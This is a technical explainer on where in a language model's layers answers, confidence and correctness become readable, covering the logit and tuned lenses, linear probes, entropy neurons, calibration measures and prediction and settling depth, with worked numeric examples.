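# Where in a Language Model's Layers Uncertainty Becomes Readable, and How This Varies with Task Difficulty

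## What it means for uncertainty to be readable at a layer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a stack of layers and turn only the last layer's result into a prediction. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also inspect the results of earlier layers, which often allow a decent guess at what the model will answer, how confidently, and whether the answer will be right. A system can use an early guess to stop computing once the prediction has settled, pass the question to a stronger model, or hold back an answer that is probably wrong. To do any of this, it has to read the right layer, which may depend on whether it is trying to predict the answer, the model's confidence, or the answer's correctness.

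### One question, 32 layers

When Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, processes the question "What is the capital of Turkey?", it splits the question into tokens and starts with a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer then updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Since models differ in how many layers they have, researchers often give a layer's position as a relative depth, which is its number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

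A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at the question mark can depend on the word "Turkey". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately and often does the factual recall. The residual stream is the running sum of these additions. After layer 32, it holds the starting vector plus 64 updates, two per layer. An early contribution stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, so it makes sense to look for a half-formed answer at layer 16.

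The prediction comes from the last token's final state. The output step rescales that state, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that is

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_{32}))$$

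The formula can be applied to layers other than layer 32. The state after layer 16, for example, is also a list of 4,096 numbers, so the same step can turn it into a next-token prediction. This technique is called the logit lens.

Suppose the final probabilities are 0.90 for Istanbul, 0.05 for Ankara and 0.05 for Izmir, treating each city as one token. Entropy sums up how spread out such a distribution is:

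$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here the three terms are 0.14, 0.22 and 0.22, or about 0.57 bits in all. Two equally likely cities would give 1 bit and four would give 2. Spreading the probability evenly over all of Llama-3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 17 bits.

### Four targets under one name

The capital of Turkey is Ankara. So this imaginary model has given a confident wrong answer to an easy question, and four things that people call "uncertainty" come apart:

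| Target | Value in the example | What one needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the model will give | Istanbul | the model's output |
| Its confidence | 0.90, or 0.57 bits of entropy | the model's output |
| Whether the answer is correct | no | an answer key |
| How hard the question is | easy, for most people | a definition of "hard" |

A tool that reads confidence would let this answer through, while a working tool that reads correctness would stop it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that real models can be confidently wrong on TruthfulQA, a benchmark full of popular misconceptions.

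Studies do not always distinguish between these targets. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) counts every wrong multiple-choice answer as uncertain, on the grounds that the right option was listed and the model lacked the knowledge to pick it. Under that rule, the wrong answer "Istanbul" counts as uncertain even when the model gives it a probability of 0.90. The study therefore compares right answers with wrong ones, so its results concern correctness and bear only indirectly on confidence.

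Liang and colleagues define their terms more strictly than most. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is right. Only confidence can be checked against an answer key. They also point out that spread depends on where it is measured. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different tokens but the same answer, so token entropy can be high even when every likely continuation means the same thing. In one of their illustrations, the spread over meanings is low because repeated samples give the same wrong answer to a maths question, yet the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is one example from a model with half a billion parameters, but it shows why one might examine hidden states even when the outputs agree.

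The same level of confidence can also reflect different kinds of uncertainty. A model asked for the capital of Georgia might divide its probability evenly between Tbilisi and Atlanta. Asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, it might divide it evenly between Astana and Almaty. Both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit, but in the Georgia case the model may have all the facts and the question is ambiguous, whereas in the Kazakhstan case the model is missing a fact (the capital is Astana). Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge would not reduce it, and the second epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the standard example of a fair coin flip, which no amount of training data would help a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. Whether uncertainty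 is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the input contains. For example, adding "the country in the Caucasus" to the Georgia question removes the ambiguity.

Some evidence suggests that these distinctions exist inside models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that Patel and colleagues found that functionally distinct internal features carry uncertainty and correctness. The paper itself separates whether the answer is right from whether the question has an answer.

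### Readable by what?

It is tempting to ask at which layer the information about, say, correctness first appears. In the strict sense of information theory that question has a dull answer. Each layer computes its states from the previous layer's states and nothing else, so all the states at layer 20 together cannot contain more information about anything than the question itself did. (The state of a single token can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

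What changes with depth is how easy the information is to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain this with encrypted messages. To someone with unlimited computing power, an intercepted message contains the enemy's plans whether or not anyone has decrypted it. To everyone else, decryption creates usable information. They make this exact by fixing a family $V$ of allowed predictors and asking how much a state $X$ helps the best of them to predict a property $Y$:

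$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_V$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured as negative log-probability, that any predictor in the family can reach. The predictor doesn't see $X$ in the first term and does in the second. If the family includes every possible predictor, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information. The difference can rise from one layer to the next when the family is limited to simple predictors, because the layers do some of the decoding for them.

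"Readable" therefore means readable by a particular reader. The model's own output step is the narrowest, since it only predicts the next token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, with weights that a researcher fits on examples with known labels, such as 1 where the model answered correctly and 0 where it did not. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of its own, can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures, but it may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the numbers. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it gets 90% right on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity. They also warn that a low score may only mean that the probe was too weak.

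*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reading point matters. The researchers gave models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, yes or no. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours of background objects that the question didn't mention. The two scores for "yes" and "no" held mainly information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

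A model can make the wrong final choice even when its output scores contain enough information to identify the right answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a two-class counterexample, illustrated here with our own numbers. Suppose the score for class zero is always 5, and the score for class one is 1 when class zero is right and 2 when class one is right. The model always picks class zero, but the right class can be determined without error from the score for class one.

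### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can recover information from a hidden state that the rest of the network does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model had the correct value in its context but output a wrong one. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

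Information can also affect a model's output at a layer where probes cannot read it well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens' states for others flipped the prediction, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count well from these tokens, but swapping their states no longer changed the prediction. Language models show something similar, though less often. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that tried to steer models by adding a vector that represents a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the output although two kinds of lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to read the answer.

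A monitor that flags bad answers only needs a signal that predicts them, whether or not the model uses that signal. Someone who claims that a model "decides" at layer 18 needs more than a probe, and has to change the state at that layer and see whether the output changes. An unchanged output is weak evidence against the claim, since the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

### Scoring a reader

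AUROC, one of two measures that recur in this literature, is the chance that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two correct answers, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two incorrect ones. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the probe ranks the correct answer higher in three and fails on 0.6 against 0.7, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would not change it.

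Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from actual success rates. Suppose a model answers ten questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets six right, a gap of 0.3, then answers ten more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets five right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is the average gap weighted by group size, which here is 0.2. A probe that gives every answer the model's overall success rate has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

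Calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise ambiguous questions, then used it to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered difficult science questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.350, better than the 0.551 of a probe trained on the correctness of easy answers. But its AUROC was only 0.435, which is worse than guessing, while the other probe's was 0.685. The ambiguity probe gave lower scores overall, which suits a model that gets only a quarter of these questions right, but it scored incorrect answers above correct ones slightly more often than not. AUROC fell in seven of the twelve combinations of model, test and reading position. The paper concludes that recognising ambiguity is too different from recognising likely errors for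 one to substitute for the other. However, the probe's training questions were Wikipedia trivia, so the subject changed along with the kind of uncertainty.

### Hard for whom?

Difficulty has at least four definitions, and they disagree.

The easiest measure of difficulty to obtain is the label that comes with a benchmark. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, labels each one easy, medium or hard. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question several times and counted how many different meanings its answers had. The counts overlapped substantially across the three labels, so for this model at least, a question's difficulty label did not reliably indicate how uncertain the model was.

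An experimenter can also set the number of reasoning steps a question requires. "What is the capital of Turkey?" takes one step, and "What is the capital of the country where Orhan Pamuk was born?" takes two. The network may not take the same number of steps, though, because it may have memorised the answer.

A third measure of difficulty is human performance. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty from which people answered it correctly. The last measure is the model's own error rate. If the model tries a question 50 times and succeeds 35 times, its error rate is 0.3.

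In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from before the model had written anything, to predict both how hard competition maths problems are for humans and how often the model solves them. They measured how well each probe's ranking of the problems matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Noise may explain some of that gap, because they estimated the largest model's success rate from five attempts per problem, but the match was still no higher than 0.64 for the smaller models, which got 50 attempts. Human difficulty can also be partly predicted from a problem's wording, since a simple method that only weighs the words scored 0.72 to 0.74.

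The two notions also match less closely as models reason for longer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the match between difficulty for humans and the probe's estimate of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably.

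A probe can also predict errors better than chance just by detecting difficulty, because models fail more often on hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied a type of model that fills in a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right, and made questions harder by corrupting the text. A probe's score distinguished corrupted from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.986, but predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.548.

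A claim that uncertainty becomes readable at layer 20 is therefore incomplete without a specified target and reader, and a claim that it becomes readable later on hard tasks also needs a definition of "hard". Once these are specified, we can measure the depth at which each target becomes readable and whether that depth changes on harder inputs.

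## Reading a prediction at every layer

The logit lens is the easiest way to get a prediction from a middle layer, because it reuses the model's own output step and needs no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that predictions from successive layers of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final one. The logit lens works much less well on several later models, so Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to fix this.

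### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies the output step (normalisation, multiplication by $W_U$, softmax) to the last token's state after any layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

At layer 32 this is the model's real output. To see what the formula leaves out at an earlier layer, write the final state as the state at layer $\ell$ plus the updates $u_k$ of all the layers still to come:

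$$p_{32} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{32} u_k\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining updates to zero. This is a fair approximation if those updates are small or mostly strengthen what the state already contains. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a 12-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place by the final layer.

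A good approximation at one layer does not guarantee a good one at the next. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a clear case of the second problem when GPT-2 small had to name a country's capital. Late in the network, one MLP's update makes the capital overtake the country as the likelier next token. Yet when the researchers applied the lens to that update alone, both words got a probability of about zero. The update is nearly perpendicular to the directions that $W_U$ associates with the two words, but adding it still shifts the sum away from the country's direction and towards the capital's.

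They therefore advise caution in applying the lens to single components. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, applies it to single components at every layer, computing the logit-lens entropy of the attention update, the MLP update and the residual stream. This can work for detection, which only requires numbers that correlate with errors, but the entropy of an MLP's update does not measure the MLP's uncertainty.

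### Why it fails in early layers

Training fits $W_U$ to final states, so earlier layers may hold a half-formed answer in a different format, and they often do. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, and the output step takes the first as the score for Ankara and the second as the score for Istanbul. If the middle layers keep the two in the opposite order and a late layer swaps them, a middle state of (1, 3) favours Ankara, but the logit lens gives Istanbul the higher score. The lens is wrong here because the middle layers hold the information in a different basis (a different set of axes).

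Belrose and colleagues found several versions of this failure. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the most recent input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

They also found a bias that persists even where the predictions look sensible. To measure it they used the KL divergence, which says how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$ and is zero when the two are equal:

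$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Averaging a layer's predictions over many texts gives an overall frequency for each token. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, these frequencies differed from those in the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart. With a bias that large in the earlier layers, some tokens will gain probability from layer to layer on nearly any input, and it is easy to mistake this for the model working out something about the question.

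Some researchers avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction before the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The matrix changes the basis, so in the two-number example it would swap the numbers back. The vector approximates what the later layers add on average. If layers 17 to 32 add nearly the same vector on every input, treating that vector as zero, as the logit lens does, introduces an error that $b_{16}$ can correct.

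For Llama-3-8B, each $A_\ell$ would have about 17 million entries. Training a new output matrix for each layer instead would require over 500 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues report that this approach needs much more training and often gives worse predictions.

To fit the correction, they ran ordinary text through the unchanged model and adjusted $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction. The correction initially changes nothing, so training starts from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. It doesn't use correct answers, so the tuned lens estimates the answer the model will give and how confident the model will be in it. If the model is going to answer Istanbul, a good tuned lens predicts Istanbul from an early layer.

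A learned lens can be much more accurate than the logit lens in the middle of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a mid-layer decoding accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08 for the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. In one example, where the model follows "best of times" with "worst", the tuned lens showed the completion emerging six layers earlier than the logit lens did, though the two lenses gave similar results in the deep layers. Six layers is a large difference when locating where a prediction becomes readable, and in this example it is due entirely to the choice of lens.

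A trained lens might also pick up patterns that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens and removing them. This tended to change the model's own output disproportionately too. They also found that a lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it. On web text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

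### Which lens to use

The tuned lens and the logit lens can produce opposite results for the same layer. Using the tuned lens, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the first layers mostly rank very common tokens highest. Later layers overturn up to about 80% of these guesses. With the logit lens, the same early layers mostly rank rare tokens highest, probably because almost all of the vocabulary is rare, so a lens that misreads the state will usually land on a rare token.

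Common tokens also call for some caution, because a tuned lens that can extract nothing from a state still lowers its training loss by falling back on overall word frequencies. A top guess of "the" may only mean that the state held little the lens could use. Gupta and colleagues tested a related concern, that common tokens dominate the training loss and so distort the lens. They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the loss alone is unlikely to produce the pattern.

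Even so, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens. They wanted to know how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read out directly, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the state will become after further processing. In the two-number example, the tuned lens would show Ankara in the middle layers, while the logit lens would show it only after the swap. Both results would be correct, but if the swap is part of the work the model has to do, a study of the model's progress should count it, and the tuned lens's trained correction hides it.

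The choice between the two lenses is easier for practical uses. A system that stops at layer 20 and applies the unmodified output step gets exactly the logit lens's prediction, even if a tuned lens would have been more accurate. If a monitor only has to detect early what the model will say, there is no reason to avoid training a tuned lens.

Most of the evidence for either lens comes from small models. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), existing logit-lens software typically runs on a single GPU or needs several passes, which in practice limits it to models below roughly 10 billion parameters.

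### Low entropy without confidence

Suppose a 32-layer model answers a multiple-choice question whose correct option is C. The table gives invented lens readings at five layers. The probabilities of the four option letters are rescaled to sum to 1, so the highest possible entropy is 2 bits.

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 | A |
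| 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.92 | A |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 | C |
| 28 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.42 | C |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.04 | C |

Layers 4 and 28 have the same entropy, although the model has hardly processed the question at layer 4 and has worked out an answer by layer 28. Option A leads at layer 4 only because "A" is also one of the most common words in English. Someone who stopped at the first layer with entropy below 0.5 bits would therefore stop at layer 4 and get the wrong option.

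One check is to run other questions through the model. If A gets 0.94 at layer 4 every time, the reading carries no information about this question. Gupta and colleagues found a milder bias of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, whose middle layers favoured option A on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Another check is the KL divergence from the final prediction, which is 4.2 bits at layer 4 and 0.16 at layer 28. But computing it requires running the model to the end, so it can't help a system decide whether to stop early.

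Real models differ in where their entropy is low. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) computed the logit-lens entropy at every layer of 12 models from four families, starting from a blank prompt and averaging over the tokens the models generated. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long plateau, and falls again only near the end. Llama's early entropy is probably low because the first layers' states are in a format that the output step doesn't decode correctly, not because the models are surest of the next word before doing any work on it.

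Within a family, large and small models had very similar curves when plotted against relative depth. An entropy threshold that works at relative depth 0.5 in one Llama model therefore has some chance of working in another Llama model, but much less chance of working in a GPT model. Ali and colleagues also counted how many of the top tokens it takes to reach a combined probability of 0.6, and found that this count rises and falls with entropy from layer to layer (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88). Entropy therefore tracks the number of candidate tokens at a layer, but it doesn't measure whether they are relevant to the question.

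### The rise at the end

In the table, entropy rises again between layers 28 and 32, although C remains the top prediction. Curth and colleagues found a similar rise in real models when they had pretrained models from several model families complete short stories about family relations. Entropy fell once the logit lens could decode family words, then rose in the last layers. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words also dipped in those layers. They suggest that the last layers may be improving calibration.

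The idea makes sense given how training works. The loss for each token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1 and 6.6 bits when $p$ is 0.01. A model that is sometimes wrong can lower its average loss by moving a little probability from its top prediction to other tokens.

Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism and traced it in GPT-2 small. Attention heads in the last layer copy in common tokens such as "and" and "a", and the last MLP pushes the state towards a frequency-weighted average of all tokens. When the researchers suppressed both effects, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They point out that earlier work missed the late drop because it tracked the answer's rank, not its probability. However, "The capital of France is" can continue with "not"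 or "the" as well as with "Paris", and some of the lost probability may belong to those continuations, so the example doesn't quite show a model hedging about a fact. Consistent with this, the drop was smaller when worked examples in the prompt made it clear that a city name should follow.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another mechanism, which barely changes the order of the candidates. Certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write strongly into directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero, so they add almost nothing directly to any token's score but make the whole state larger. The final normalisation then divides the state by its size, which shrinks all the scores together. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the scores gives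 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the top token stays the same but the model is less confident in it.

To test this account, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average value, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its scale constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had similar effects on the model's loss. For entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the scale was held constant. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In text that repeats an earlier passage, where a model can easily assign too much probability to one next token, these neurons raised the entropy of the prediction.

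A logit lens applied before the last layer misses all of this, so it can give the right answer with the wrong confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) measured this miscalibration in *Calibration Across Layers*. On MMLU's humanities questions, the accuracy of Phi-2's layer-by-layer predictions starts to rise at layer 22 and levels off at layer 26. Calibration error increases over layers 25 to 28, then falls over layers 28 to 31 with little change in accuracy. A monitor that reads Phi-2 at layer 28 would therefore get nearly the same answers as at the final layer, but a poor estimate of how far to trust them. Even with the same method and questions, accurate answers can be read at an earlier layer than well-calibrated confidence.

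The late correction is common but not universal. *RKSC* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B as it checked solutions to hard science questions. Entropy dropped in the middle layers and then changed by less than 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) from layer 19 to layer 28, the last. The last layers don't always improve calibration either. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), calibration in English improved steadily with depth, but for many other languages it was best before the output (after layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3) and then got worse. The paper suggests that the last layers specialise in producing English.

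Entropy neurons don't explain why a model's confidence differs before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models from before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties.

### When the middle layers were more accurate

Stopping at an earlier layer can improve accuracy, so late layers must do more than adjust confidence. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reported an influential early example. It tested models on text classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts all the examples had wrong labels; for instance, every positive film review might be labelled negative. The models tended to copy the pattern of errors, and the paper used the logit lens to see where in the network this happened.

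Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. It then diverged, at about the same layer for a given model in nearly every dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After the split, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%.

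Switching off only the late attention heads worked about as well (47.6%), while switching off only the late MLPs had almost no effect (38.0%). This is consistent with late heads attending to the earlier examples and copying their labels. Across 14 datasets, removing just five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones.

The study's results support a narrower claim than its title, which suggests that middle layers hold the truth and late layers corrupt it. When GPT-J's examples were correct, switching off the late layers lowered its accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the gain with false examples was under one percentage point, within the margin of error. Someone who doesn't know whether a prompt's examples are correct therefore can't tell which layer's prediction to trust. The differences between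 layers may be more useful than the prediction at any single layer. Belrose and colleagues used the whole sequence of tuned-lens predictions to detect prompts with hidden malicious instructions, often with nearly perfect accuracy.

Researchers still find similar cases. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find the layers at which models suppress the correct answer when they count characters. Curth and colleagues found that on their longest family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning was up to 50% accurate at middle layers but only 10% accurate at the last, where its top prediction was often a blank line like those on worksheets. They attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

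## The layer at which a prediction settles

A lens produces one prediction per layer. To compare thousands of questions, researchers often reduce this sequence to one number, the layer at which the prediction stops changing. If predictions settled later when models were uncertain, this number would measure uncertainty. The evidence so far is mixed. When models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, wrong answers settle slightly later than right ones. But when models write long chains of thought, responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tend to be right more often.

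### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth for image classifiers. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were most similar to that of the image being classified, and took the most common label among them as the layer's prediction. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and stays the same in all later layers.

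The measure matched intuitions about difficulty. Its average was lowest for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), higher for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10 (photos in 10 classes), and highest for CIFAR100 (photos in 100 classes). The images whose predictions settled only at the very end of the network were mislabelled or confusing to look at.

To relate depth to uncertainty, the researchers trained 250 copies of a network on different random subsets of the data. When an image's average prediction depth was low, nearly all the copies gave it the same label. When the depth was high, the label often depended on the copy. Predictions that settled early were usually correct, and more often so than those that settled late, but on some images most copies settled early on the same wrong label. A language model might likewise settle early on Istanbul as the capital of Turkey if that error appeared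 often in its training data.

In a language model, a lens can replace the vote among training images. Prediction depth is then the earliest layer from which onward the lens's top token matches the model's final top token.

### Settling depth

Prediction depth ignores confidence. A layer that gives B a probability of 0.41 and C 0.40 counts the same as one that gives B 0.99. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole distributions instead. They apply the logit lens at each layer and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its prediction $p_\ell$ and the final prediction $p_L$:

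$$\text{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) = H\Big(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(p_L) + H(p_\ell)}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. In bits, it ranges from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 1, when they have no token in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and bounded.

The settling depth $c$ is the first layer at which the running minimum of this divergence is no higher than a threshold $g$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5:

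$$c = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j \le \ell} \text{JSD}(p_L, p_j) \le g\Big\}$$

Here is an invented example with ten layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | A | A | C | C | B | C | B | B | B | B |
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

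The prediction depth is 7, because B leads at layer 5 but loses the lead to C at layer 6. The settling depth is 5, because the running minimum of the divergence stays at 0.45 even though the divergence rises back to 0.7 at layer 6.

The running minimum does not change the settling layer, because it first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself. Chen and colleagues introduce it "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but a strict rule would require the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer too, which would give layer 7 in this example.

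Settling depth also does not distinguish changes of answer from changes of confidence. Suppose the final probabilities are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. A layer with these two numbers swapped ranks C first, but its divergence is only 0.28 bits, so it counts as settled. If a layer instead gives "the" almost all the probability, while the final prediction gives it 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens, the divergence is 0.61 bits. That layer counts as unsettled even though "the" ranks first in both. The late drop in confidence that many models show can therefore delay settling even when the top token stopped changing much earlier.

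### Wrong answers settle slightly later

Kim and colleagues asked whether models settle on an answer at a later layer when they get the question wrong. They applied the tuned lens to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets. At each layer, they kept only the scores of the answer letters and turned these into probabilities. They then tracked the probability of the letter the model eventually chose, averaging it separately over right and wrong answers.

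In every model, the curves for right and wrong answers rose abruptly at about the same layers. After the rise, the curve for wrong answers was lower, so the models were less confident in them. Prediction depths also clustered at the same layers for right and wrong answers. The paper concludes that models commit to an answer at specific layers "largely independent of output uncertainty".

The paper's own correlations make that conclusion look too strong. Kim and colleagues correlated prediction depth with whether the answer was wrong for each model and dataset, giving 85 correlations because some datasets come in several versions. According to the text, 80% of them are below 0.300 and 97% are positive, but in the table 58 (68%) are below 0.300 and 81 (95%) are positive. The average of all 85 is 0.23 and the highest is 0.484. Three of the four negative values come from the two Mistral models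 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

If settling depth were unrelated to errors, about half of these correlations would be negative. Their average of 0.23 is still weak. It would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63, and the highest correlation to about 0.78, if half the answers were wrong and the depths for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

This is compatible with the matching curves, because an average can hide a minority of late cases. If 80% of wrong answers settled at layer 20, like the right ones, and 20% settled at layer 24, the average curve would still jump at layer 20. The layer at which an answer settles depends mostly on the model, and wrong answers tend to settle slightly later. Prediction depth alone would detect errors poorly, though usually better than guessing.

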